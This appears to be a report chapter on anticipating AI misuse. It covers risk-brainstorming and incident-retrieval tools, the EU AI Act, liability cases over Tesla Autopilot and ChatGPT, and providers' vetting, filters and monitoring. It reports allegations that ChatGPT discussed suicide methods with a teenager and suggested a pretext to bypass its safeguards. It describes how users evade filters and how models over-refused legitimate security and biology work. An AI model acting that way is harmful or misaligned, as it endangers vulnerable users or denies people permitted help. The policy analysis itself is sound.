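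Herdel and colleagues also checked the list against 75 uses they had found in 97 research articles. GPT-4 had covered 96% of them, counting loose matches. One of the three it missed was smart glasses that display the names and social-media activity of the people in view. Two Harvard students built something very close to this with Meta's glasses the same year. Kurze and Roselius had described the idea in a 2011 conference paper, so an ordinary literature search found a misuse that the model missed.

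Herdel and colleagues warn that a model's built-in safeguards may make it omit risky uses, the ones a review most needs. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3 or GPT-4 and would probably write better lists of uses, but stronger safeguards could still make them omit more of the risky ones.

The benefit also seems to depend on the subject. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people brainstormed in teams, with or without AI help. AI help improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates donor kidneys, which requires specialist knowledge to assess. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI offer only hints early on, and only when a team gets stuck. Later it can take over more of the tedious work of sorting ideas. This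 seems sensible, since a team that begins with a finished list may not look for uses beyond it.

### Looking up past incidents

A team can also start from past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description of a new product and searches 2,034 recorded incidents for relevant ones. It shows the best matches with their sources. A language model then writes a scenario for how something similar could happen with the new product and suggests countermeasures.

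GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, first describes the product and every incident by the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application and the intended users. RiskLens then scores each incident with the formula

score = σ(w₁m₁ + … + w₈m₈ + w₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a particular feature and 0 otherwise, and s measures how similar their descriptions are. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology raised the score most, followed by a shared field of application.

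Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler method that matches only the wording of the descriptions. They used GPT-4o to judge which method found the more relevant incident for 50 products, and it chose RiskLens in 86% of comparisons. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler method found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The phishing case is more useful to someone reviewing Selzy for misuse.

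However, RiskLens was also trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so the test partly measures how well it learned to reproduce them. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which is somewhat reassuring. In a later version, Tang and colleagues added 13 features that participants in their user study had asked for, such as vulnerable groups, national law and existing safeguards. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens in 91% of comparisons, but they had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect the same requests.

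In the user study, 21 people with experience of AI, mostly from universities, sketched a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and most people would probably rate a plan higher after spending more time on it, even without RiskLens.

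Incident retrieval can find only recorded incidents, and a collection of AI incidents may omit the most useful precedent. The best warning that police might misuse Flock's license plate readers was that officers had searched older police databases for personal reasons. Those databases weren't AI systems, so a reviewer who searched only AI incidents could have missed this precedent.

### Red-teaming and consultation

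Red-teaming requires a working system or at least a prototype, and it produces evidence of what the system did. At the voice-cloning company, testers might try to clone a stranger's voice from a podcast or get a fake publisher approved. If they succeed, the company knows that a safeguard has failed, but if they don't, it knows only that these testers couldn't get past it.

The rules testers work under limit which uses they can find. Testers barred from using other companies' products, for example, could not have found what the Harvard students did with Meta's glasses.

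Ordinary red-teaming reveals little about misuse that looks like normal use, such as a police officer's improper search for a number plate. It would be more useful to have an officer track a colleague who has volunteered and see how long a supervisor takes to notice. This would test the police department as well as the software.

Outsiders can rarely judge how well companies do any of this. Govers and colleagues cite a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide red-teaming practices, and note that some researchers call red-teaming "security theatre".

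People who know the setting may foresee misuse without any special method, as the criminologist Ian Adams said of policing and plate readers. Someone who works at a women's shelter would probably have raised the risk of stalking at the first meeting. A team that consults such people can learn who has a motive for misuse, what people already do with older tools, and which safeguards they ignore.

The studies above mostly used substitutes for such people. Only 15% of the AHA! workers who answered the question thought an AI system had ever affected them badly. Some teams in the 2026 workshops chose a person the system might affect and imagined what that person would see, hear and feel. This is better than considering only customers, but a team can imagine only what it already knows. Consulting real people leaves gaps too. A company can't easily find the father in the phone scam before the scam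 happens, and a few narrators can't speak for everyone whose voice is online.

### Longer lists and correct predictions

The evaluations of AHA!, Farsight, ExploreGen and RiskLens measured how many scenarios a method produced or how relevant, realistic or useful they seemed. None compared the scenarios with what people later did with the product. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trained language models on harms reported in the news and judged the new harms the models wrote by their coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, also without comparing them with what people later did.

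Plausibility does not reliably predict how a system will be used. Many plausible scenarios never happen, and few reviewers would have rated the antisemitic trick with portable ovens in Google's image search as highly plausible.

Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens on products and incidents from before November 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o still rated its suggestions better in 85% of comparisons, even though AI agents had grown from 1% of the products to 18%. This suggests that the method works on new kinds of product. It does not show that RiskLens can forecast incidents, because GPT-4o judged whether an incident seemed relevant to a product, and nobody checked whether the product went on to cause a similar one.

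To test how well different methods predict misuse, researchers could have teams use them to list possible misuses of products that are about to launch, seal the lists, and compare them with recorded misuse a few years later. They would need to count false alarms as well as misses, because a list of every conceivable misuse would miss nothing but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. A test on old products would be quicker, but any language model used in it may have been trained on reports of the incidents.

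Even the sealed test would count some correct predictions as wrong. Incident databases miss a lot of misuse that draws little attention, and a prediction would also look wrong if the company read the list and prevented the misuse. Keeping the list from the company would solve the second problem, but it would be hard to justify if the list included serious harms. Without evidence from such a test, a company can fairly say that Farsight helps its staff think of more harms, but not that it helps them think of the ones that will occur.

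### Whether foresight has a limit in principle

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that would remain even with better methods. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

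Unintended uses fit the first half of the dilemma well. How people use a tool depends on what they want and what other tools they have, which its designers can't fully know. In the Farsight study, participants most often said that the hardest part of the task was imagining possible uses. One said that people often don't discover the unusual cases "until you actually work with it".

General-purpose models make it harder to foresee uses nobody proposed. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) that developers used to build a model for one problem, so assessing the model was much the same as assessing its use. Now one model serves many uses, and the same error rate may be harmless in summaries of film reviews but dangerous in summaries of contracts. The researchers found that existing tools, including Farsight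 and ExploreGen, do not identify the risks of a particular use in its full context.

Much misuse, such as undressing people in photographs or cloning voices for fraud, isn't new, so a company can look it up. It also doesn't have to foresee every detail. School police in Georgia used Flock's camera network to check pupils' addresses. To foresee this kind of use, Flock needed only to expect that some officers with access to thousands of camera networks would search them for reasons other than crime.

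This reply holds for most of the harmful cases described so far, and it is a good reason to consult past incidents and experienced people before brainstorming. It doesn't help with the first misuse of a new kind, such as that of the portable ovens. A company also can't learn from known patterns how often a misuse will happen with its own product, which it needs to know when a safeguard would inconvenience honest customers.

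The second half of the dilemma depends on how the provider supplies the product. A company that releases a model for download can't change the copies people already have. Flock runs its software centrally, so it could still make safeguards compulsory across its whole network, though by then thousands of police users relied on the system.

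## What the law expects a provider to foresee

Companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for misuse, but the law sets some minimum standards. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to assess foreseeable misuse before selling them. Product liability law can make a company pay after someone has been hurt, even if the user ignored the instructions.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

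The Act's most demanding general rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others perform listed tasks, such as scoring exams, assessing credit and, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes, sorting CVs for recruitment.

Whether a system falls into this class depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider states in its own materials. The provider therefore has a lot of influence over which rules it must follow.

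The provider of a high-risk system must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines broadly enough to include misuse by people who mean no harm. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of both the intended purpose and such misuse throughout the system's life. The provider should first reduce those risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the intended purpose and describe any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

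The deployer's main duty, under Article 26, is to make sure its staff follow those instructions. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and it must suspend use and tell the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. A breach by either party can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it relies heavily on the instructions. The Act's preamble says that providers need not give a system extra training solely to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. A provider might therefore address some risks mainly with a warning, although the judges in Wisconsin and the detective in Detroit had been given warnings too.

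### An office assistant that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions about a customer's files. Its terms forbid customers from using it to screen CVs. A recruiter at a logistics firm has 300 applications to read, so she uploads them and asks for the best twenty. The assistant's list leaves out a man who took two years off to care for his mother, and nobody at the firm reads his application.

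If the terms alone determined the intended purpose, the assistant would not be high-risk. Its provider would have no duty under Article 9 to assess foreseeable misuse, because that duty covers only high-risk systems. This would be odd, because by banning CV screening the provider would avoid having to assess the danger of a use it had clearly thought of.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment in May 2026, would partly close this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses, regulators would treat its intended purpose as including those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms would not help a provider whose examples or general marketing promote it.

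So if the company's website promises help "for every team" and shows a personnel manager comparing candidates, the assistant would be high-risk despite the ban. If the website, contract, instructions and sales materials all clearly rule out recruitment, it probably would not be.

The Commission still treats foreseeable misuse as separate from the intended purpose. The assistant does not become high-risk just because some recruiters will predictably upload CVs to it. Such use counts against the provider only if the provider has described the product too loosely.

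Without a rule like this, any company could escape the high-risk duties by adding a sentence to its terms. Providers of general-purpose assistants can reasonably object that their products could perform many of the tasks on the list, and that meeting the full requirements for each would be very expensive. But the draft would also let a provider avoid that expense by making its wording consistent, without blocking CV screening or checking whether customers do it, and recruiters could carry on as before. The EU's ban on undressing software is stricter because it requires technical safeguards.

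The logistics firm may also have a problem, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The firm would have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and show that it meets the Act's requirements, although it did not build the software and can't inspect the model. The original provider would normally have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear ban therefore protects the provider here too. The firm would probably do better to buy a tool made for recruitment.

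It is less clear when a firm has changed the purpose. One recruiter uploading CVs once may not be enough, but a written procedure for the whole personnel department looks much more like a change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, only one of which had been published by then. Even after the duties begin, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court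 of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Meanwhile, the rejected applicant can rely on existing discrimination and data protection law.

### When a maker is liable for misuse

In most American states, a maker is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, its design or a missing warning. Courts have long expected makers to allow for imperfect users. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), General Motors argued that it did not have to design for collisions because nobody intends a car to collide. A federal appeals court rejected that argument because collisions are a predictable part of driving.

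*LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980) involved more obvious misuse. A drunk driver drove a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour, and the tread came off a tyre that was not safe for sustained driving above 85. The appeals court upheld a judgment against Ford, which made the car. Ford had marketed it to young drivers for its performance, so it should have expected some of them to drive very fast and should have warned them about the tyres.

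Courts use two main tests for a defective design, and Florida uses both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

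Under either test, a maker is liable only if the defect helped cause the injury, and a jury can divide the blame between the maker and the user. A maker may also escape liability if the misuse was so unusual that nobody could have expected it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the way children behave. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract cannot remove the maker's liability to an injured person.

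The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and some loss of data. It does not cover losing a chance at a job, so it would not help the man the office assistant left off its list.

### Tesla's Autopilot outside its operating limits

Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla warns drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. But the software let people switch it on elsewhere.

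The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot for almost three years. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that NHTSA examined 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been on. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

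NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten or more in 19 of those 59. Where there was data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers had either not braked or braked less than a second before impact.

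These drivers had satisfied Tesla's check for attention, which measured force on the steering wheel and so could detect a hand but not where the driver was looking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* also describes owners fooling the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on driver engagement with a system that could do so much of the driving. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and turned off its own steering when they did, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA added that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". It concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an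 apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA's investigation found strong evidence that many drivers using Autopilot stopped paying attention in a way Tesla could have expected. It did not show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla receives crash data mainly when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes that police report, so the true crash rate was uncertain.

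Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings and controls, under the official subject "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the remedy by January 2026, but that figure doesn't measure whether the remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a second investigation, which the agency opened in April 2024 after further crashes and its own early tests of updated cars raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily turn that part off again, much as police departments could leave Flock's case-number requirement off.

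### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from work along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

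McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla should have used map data to keep Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for (geofencing) and monitored drivers better, and that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. They cited the name Autopilot and public statements by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, as evidence that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. In a 2016 video, Tesla had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

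The plaintiffs' best evidence was that the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in the three months he owned it, including once on the day of the crash, because he had ignored its warnings. Each time, he could get Autopilot back by shifting into park and then back into drive. One of their experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

In a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. He drove that road every week and knew about the stop sign. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

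Tesla also argued that its design was normal or better for 2019. More than 70 models offered driver assistance, but only one, a Cadillac that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, used geofencing. Only four used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla maintained that no car then on sale could have stopped in those conditions. It also argued that if makers had to pay whenever a safety feature emboldened a reckless driver, they would introduce such features more slowly and more people would die.

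The argument about the accelerator is serious because it makes it hard to be sure that a different Autopilot would have changed anything that night. Tesla is less convincing on what it could have foreseen. Its manual warned against using Autopilot on roads like this one, and its software had repeatedly detected this driver ignoring warnings. Tesla told the court that a map-based limit didn't suit its camera-based system, but in the same motion it mentions that it had flagged this road for reduced speed, so the car could evidently treat some roads differently from others.

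In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury put the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). If a court applying the new European directive found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

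Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. The Chamber argues that the verdict would force car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

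The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and a Florida appeals court had already rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

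### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

According to their complaint, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help write a note. OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. The parents later also alleged that, in the year before his death, OpenAI had weakened its rules on such conversations to keep people using the product.

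In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had avoided some of its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

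Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to behave. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested one of those harmless reasons, that Adam was asking for a story.

The two sides therefore disagree about what the intended purpose was. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an assistant for almost any subject, and a teenager who confides in it uses it much as many other people do. If the family's account is right, this was largely a failure of the safeguards during ordinary use, and calling it misuse is misleading. OpenAI can answer that it had explicitly excluded this use and that Adam bypassed the safeguards it had built against it.

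California law makes misuse a difficult defence to win outright. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the defendant must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms may weaken its defence, since prohibiting a use shows that the company thought of it. The company also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Even if the defence doesn't defeat the claim, a jury can still reduce the award because of foreseeable misuse.

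OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury would have to decide how much difference the chatbot made to someone who was already in danger. The company can also point out that if a chatbot ended every conversation about suicide, it would turn away people who might have taken its advice to call a helpline. That is a reason for careful design, but it would not excuse what the parents allege ChatGPT told their son.

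The parents' product liability claims also depend on whether a chatbot counts as a product, because American courts have traditionally treated ideas and words differently from goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against Character.AI, another chatbot company, to go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

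## Restricting who can use a system and for what

Warnings alone often fail to prevent a misuse that a provider foresees, so many providers also restrict their systems. They can leave out a function, choose their customers, block particular requests, monitor what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Most of these restrictions work only while the provider runs the system on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet. Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, people can use an AI system but don't get enough information to change it or build their own version. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which functions. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting round the use controls by altering or copying the system.

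Use controls can be part of the software or of the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want anyone to diagnose patients with its language model could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis.

A developer can instead publish some information about a system and withhold the rest, but Shevlane argues that no amount of information lets people do only good things with the system. Researchers at Microsoft released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. People either couldn't use the chatbot or found substitute code online and could use all of it. A provider that hosts the chatbot can require users to log in and can withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful.

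### Leaving functions out

Microsoft's Azure Face service analyses faces in pictures that customers send. The company has removed the functions that inferred a person's emotions and gender, and limited those that estimate age or describe a smile, hair or make-up, because customers could misuse them, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*

A provider can also keep a function but narrow it. Shevlane describes a Google service that recognised only certain celebrities, and only for customers Google approved. It might identify an actor in a film clip, but it would have been useless to the Harvard students who identified strangers through camera glasses. Developers of image models have narrowed what their models can draw by changing the training data. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI, which filtered violent and sexual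 images out of the training data for DALL-E 2.

A provider can remove a function without knowing anything about its customers, as long as it knows which misuse depends on that function. But everyone then loses the function, including a blind person who would like to know how a friend across the table is feeling.

Removing functions doesn't help when the misuse depends on the same function as the intended use. The Wisconsin judges, for example, gave too much weight to the estimate that COMPAS is designed to produce. Similarly, a police officer can track his former wife with an ordinary number-plate search.

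### Vetting customers and their purposes

Anyone with an Azure account can use Microsoft's software to find the faces in a picture. A customer who wants to identify those faces must apply to Microsoft and choose a use from its approved list. Only "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team, are eligible. Microsoft's 2020 ban on use by American police departments still applies, and every customer who sets up the service must agree not to use it for a police department in the United States. Microsoft introduced the approval scheme, called Limited Access, in 2022 and gave existing customers a year to get approval or lose face recognition, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

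Microsoft's *Limited Access* explains that a customer who wants to clone a voice must also get the speaker's written permission and upload a recording of the speaker acknowledging that the customer will create a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft may then compare that recording with the training audio to check that both come from the same person. Customers must also tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* describes a similar application and consent procedure for a newer model.

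A recorded statement is much better evidence than a customer's promise. It would stop someone who had only a stranger's podcast, but because the narrator consented, it would not stop the publisher's employee in the earlier misuse case, who cuts a plea for money out of a crime novel. The managed-customer rule is cruder. An account team may learn what a customer is doing, but the rule also excludes small organisations with good purposes.

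OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now vet customers for work in computer security and biology. Security staff have to do much of what attackers do, such as looking for software flaws and breaking into systems to prove the flaws are real. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading AI models were refusing many requests from security staff. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for them, each with fewer blocks than an ordinary account.

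| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for this | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
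| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A small testing firm without industry accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and a firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level.

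OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the company's general models, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced hacking requests in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the general model itself still refused the requests.

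This test shows that approved customers get answers, but not how many misuse them. OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's guide don't say how many applicants the companies have refused, or how many approved customers they have caught breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges the company does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI relies even more heavily on vetting in biology. According to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained this research model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and made vetting the main safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, but no automatic filter blocks its answers in real time. OpenAI checks that an applicant has a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use and the ability to control who uses the model. The separate terms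 for OpenAI's mainline models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, also require the research to fit the institution's mission.

To vet applicants, a provider needs reliable evidence of who they are and why they want access. This should keep out many strangers with bad intentions and no credentials. But applicants can lie about their purpose, and the provider can't tell from an application what someone will do six months later. The officers who used Flock's cameras to track their former romantic partners would have passed nearly any identity check, because they were in fact police officers.

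Vetting also favours people backed by institutions. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level of Anthropic's security programme, however skilled they are. That may be reasonable when a company has little else to judge applicants by, but it denies these researchers tools that a large firm's staff can use.

Stolen accounts are another weakness, because a thief gets the owner's access without going through the checks. Since September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's security programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes an account harder to steal but doesn't stop its owner from misusing it.

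### Refusing requests at the moment of use

A provider can train a model to refuse certain requests and add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. It tries to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as breaking into a system to test it. It allows many lower-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, and intends to allow plainly benign ones, such as fixing known flaws.

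The classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets it to block some that are probably harmless. The company calls these the "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but frustrates more users who mean no harm.

To leave a very wide safety margin, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions at launch and had a less capable model answer them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced how often this happened by about 85% in the company's tests that August. People could then ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, though it still wouldn't help with professional virology or drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't report how many the classifier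 missed. The company has since opened a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards.

Some users get exemptions quickly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes being blocked by Anthropic's filter and getting approval for security work within days, although some uses remained off limits.

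A filter needs only the request and the answer, so it works even when the user is anonymous, and it can act before any harm happens. But the provider usually can't tell from the words what someone will do with an answer. A person may give a false reason, or divide a job into parts that look ordinary. The alleged misuse in Derbyshire would have been hard to filter because it involved routine drafting.

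Providers also have to decide whether to tell users about a filter. Anderljung and Hazell argue that methods of detecting misuse often work best when few people know the details. Anthropic tried this with one of Fable 5's safeguards and didn't tell users when it acted. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that people can't probe a hidden safeguard for weaknesses, so it can be narrower and affect fewer honest users. Anthropic then apologised and made the safeguard visible. That was the right decision, since a researcher who doesn't know that a filter has altered an answer may draw false conclusions from it.

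### Monitoring use over time

A pattern across many requests from the same account can reveal more than a single request. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers investigate users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, which should be more accurate than judging each request alone. Flock's audit tool looks for such patterns in officers' searches.

To detect misuse, the provider needs records it can link to an account and some idea of what normal use looks like, which a customer's stated purpose helps to establish. OpenAI tries to detect customers of GPT-Rosalind whose activity doesn't fit the purpose it approved. A vaccine laboratory that began asking how to break into computers would stand out, though the same questions would be normal from a security firm. But since OpenAI doesn't block the model's answers in real time, its reviewers may discover misuse only after the customer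 has the answer.

Privacy limits how much a provider can monitor. A drug company may not want another company to read its unpublished research, and a hospital may have legal reasons not to share patients' records. Anthropic requires members of its security programme to let it retain their data, but it makes exceptions for some organisations' internal work. These exceptions leave it with less evidence if one of those organisations misuses a model.

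Companies partly make up for this by asking customers to monitor themselves. Under OpenAI's biology terms, customers must appoint someone to handle insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. An honest employer can see things that OpenAI can't, such as what an employee does with an answer in the laboratory. This arrangement fails if the employer approves of the misuse, or if nobody checks, as happened in several police departments that used Flock.

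Providers can also make a system's output traceable, for example by keeping copies of it or by adding a hidden mark to pictures and text. Anderljung and Hazell favor such measures because they interfere little with legitimate use. However, someone can remove the mark from a text by having another program rephrase the text. Traceability also does little about misuse that others never see, such as a file a manager privately keeps on an employee.

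### Suspending a customer

If a provider finds misuse, it can limit or end the customer's access. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend members of its security programme without a refund, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Someone has to decide whether the evidence connecting the misuse to an account is good enough. A mistake could, for example, leave a hospital's security team without its tools during an attack.

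Suspending a user can't undo harm or take back answers they have already saved. It also works poorly if they can open a new account under another name, which is a further reason for identity checks. A banned user can still go to another provider, which usually has no way of knowing about the ban.

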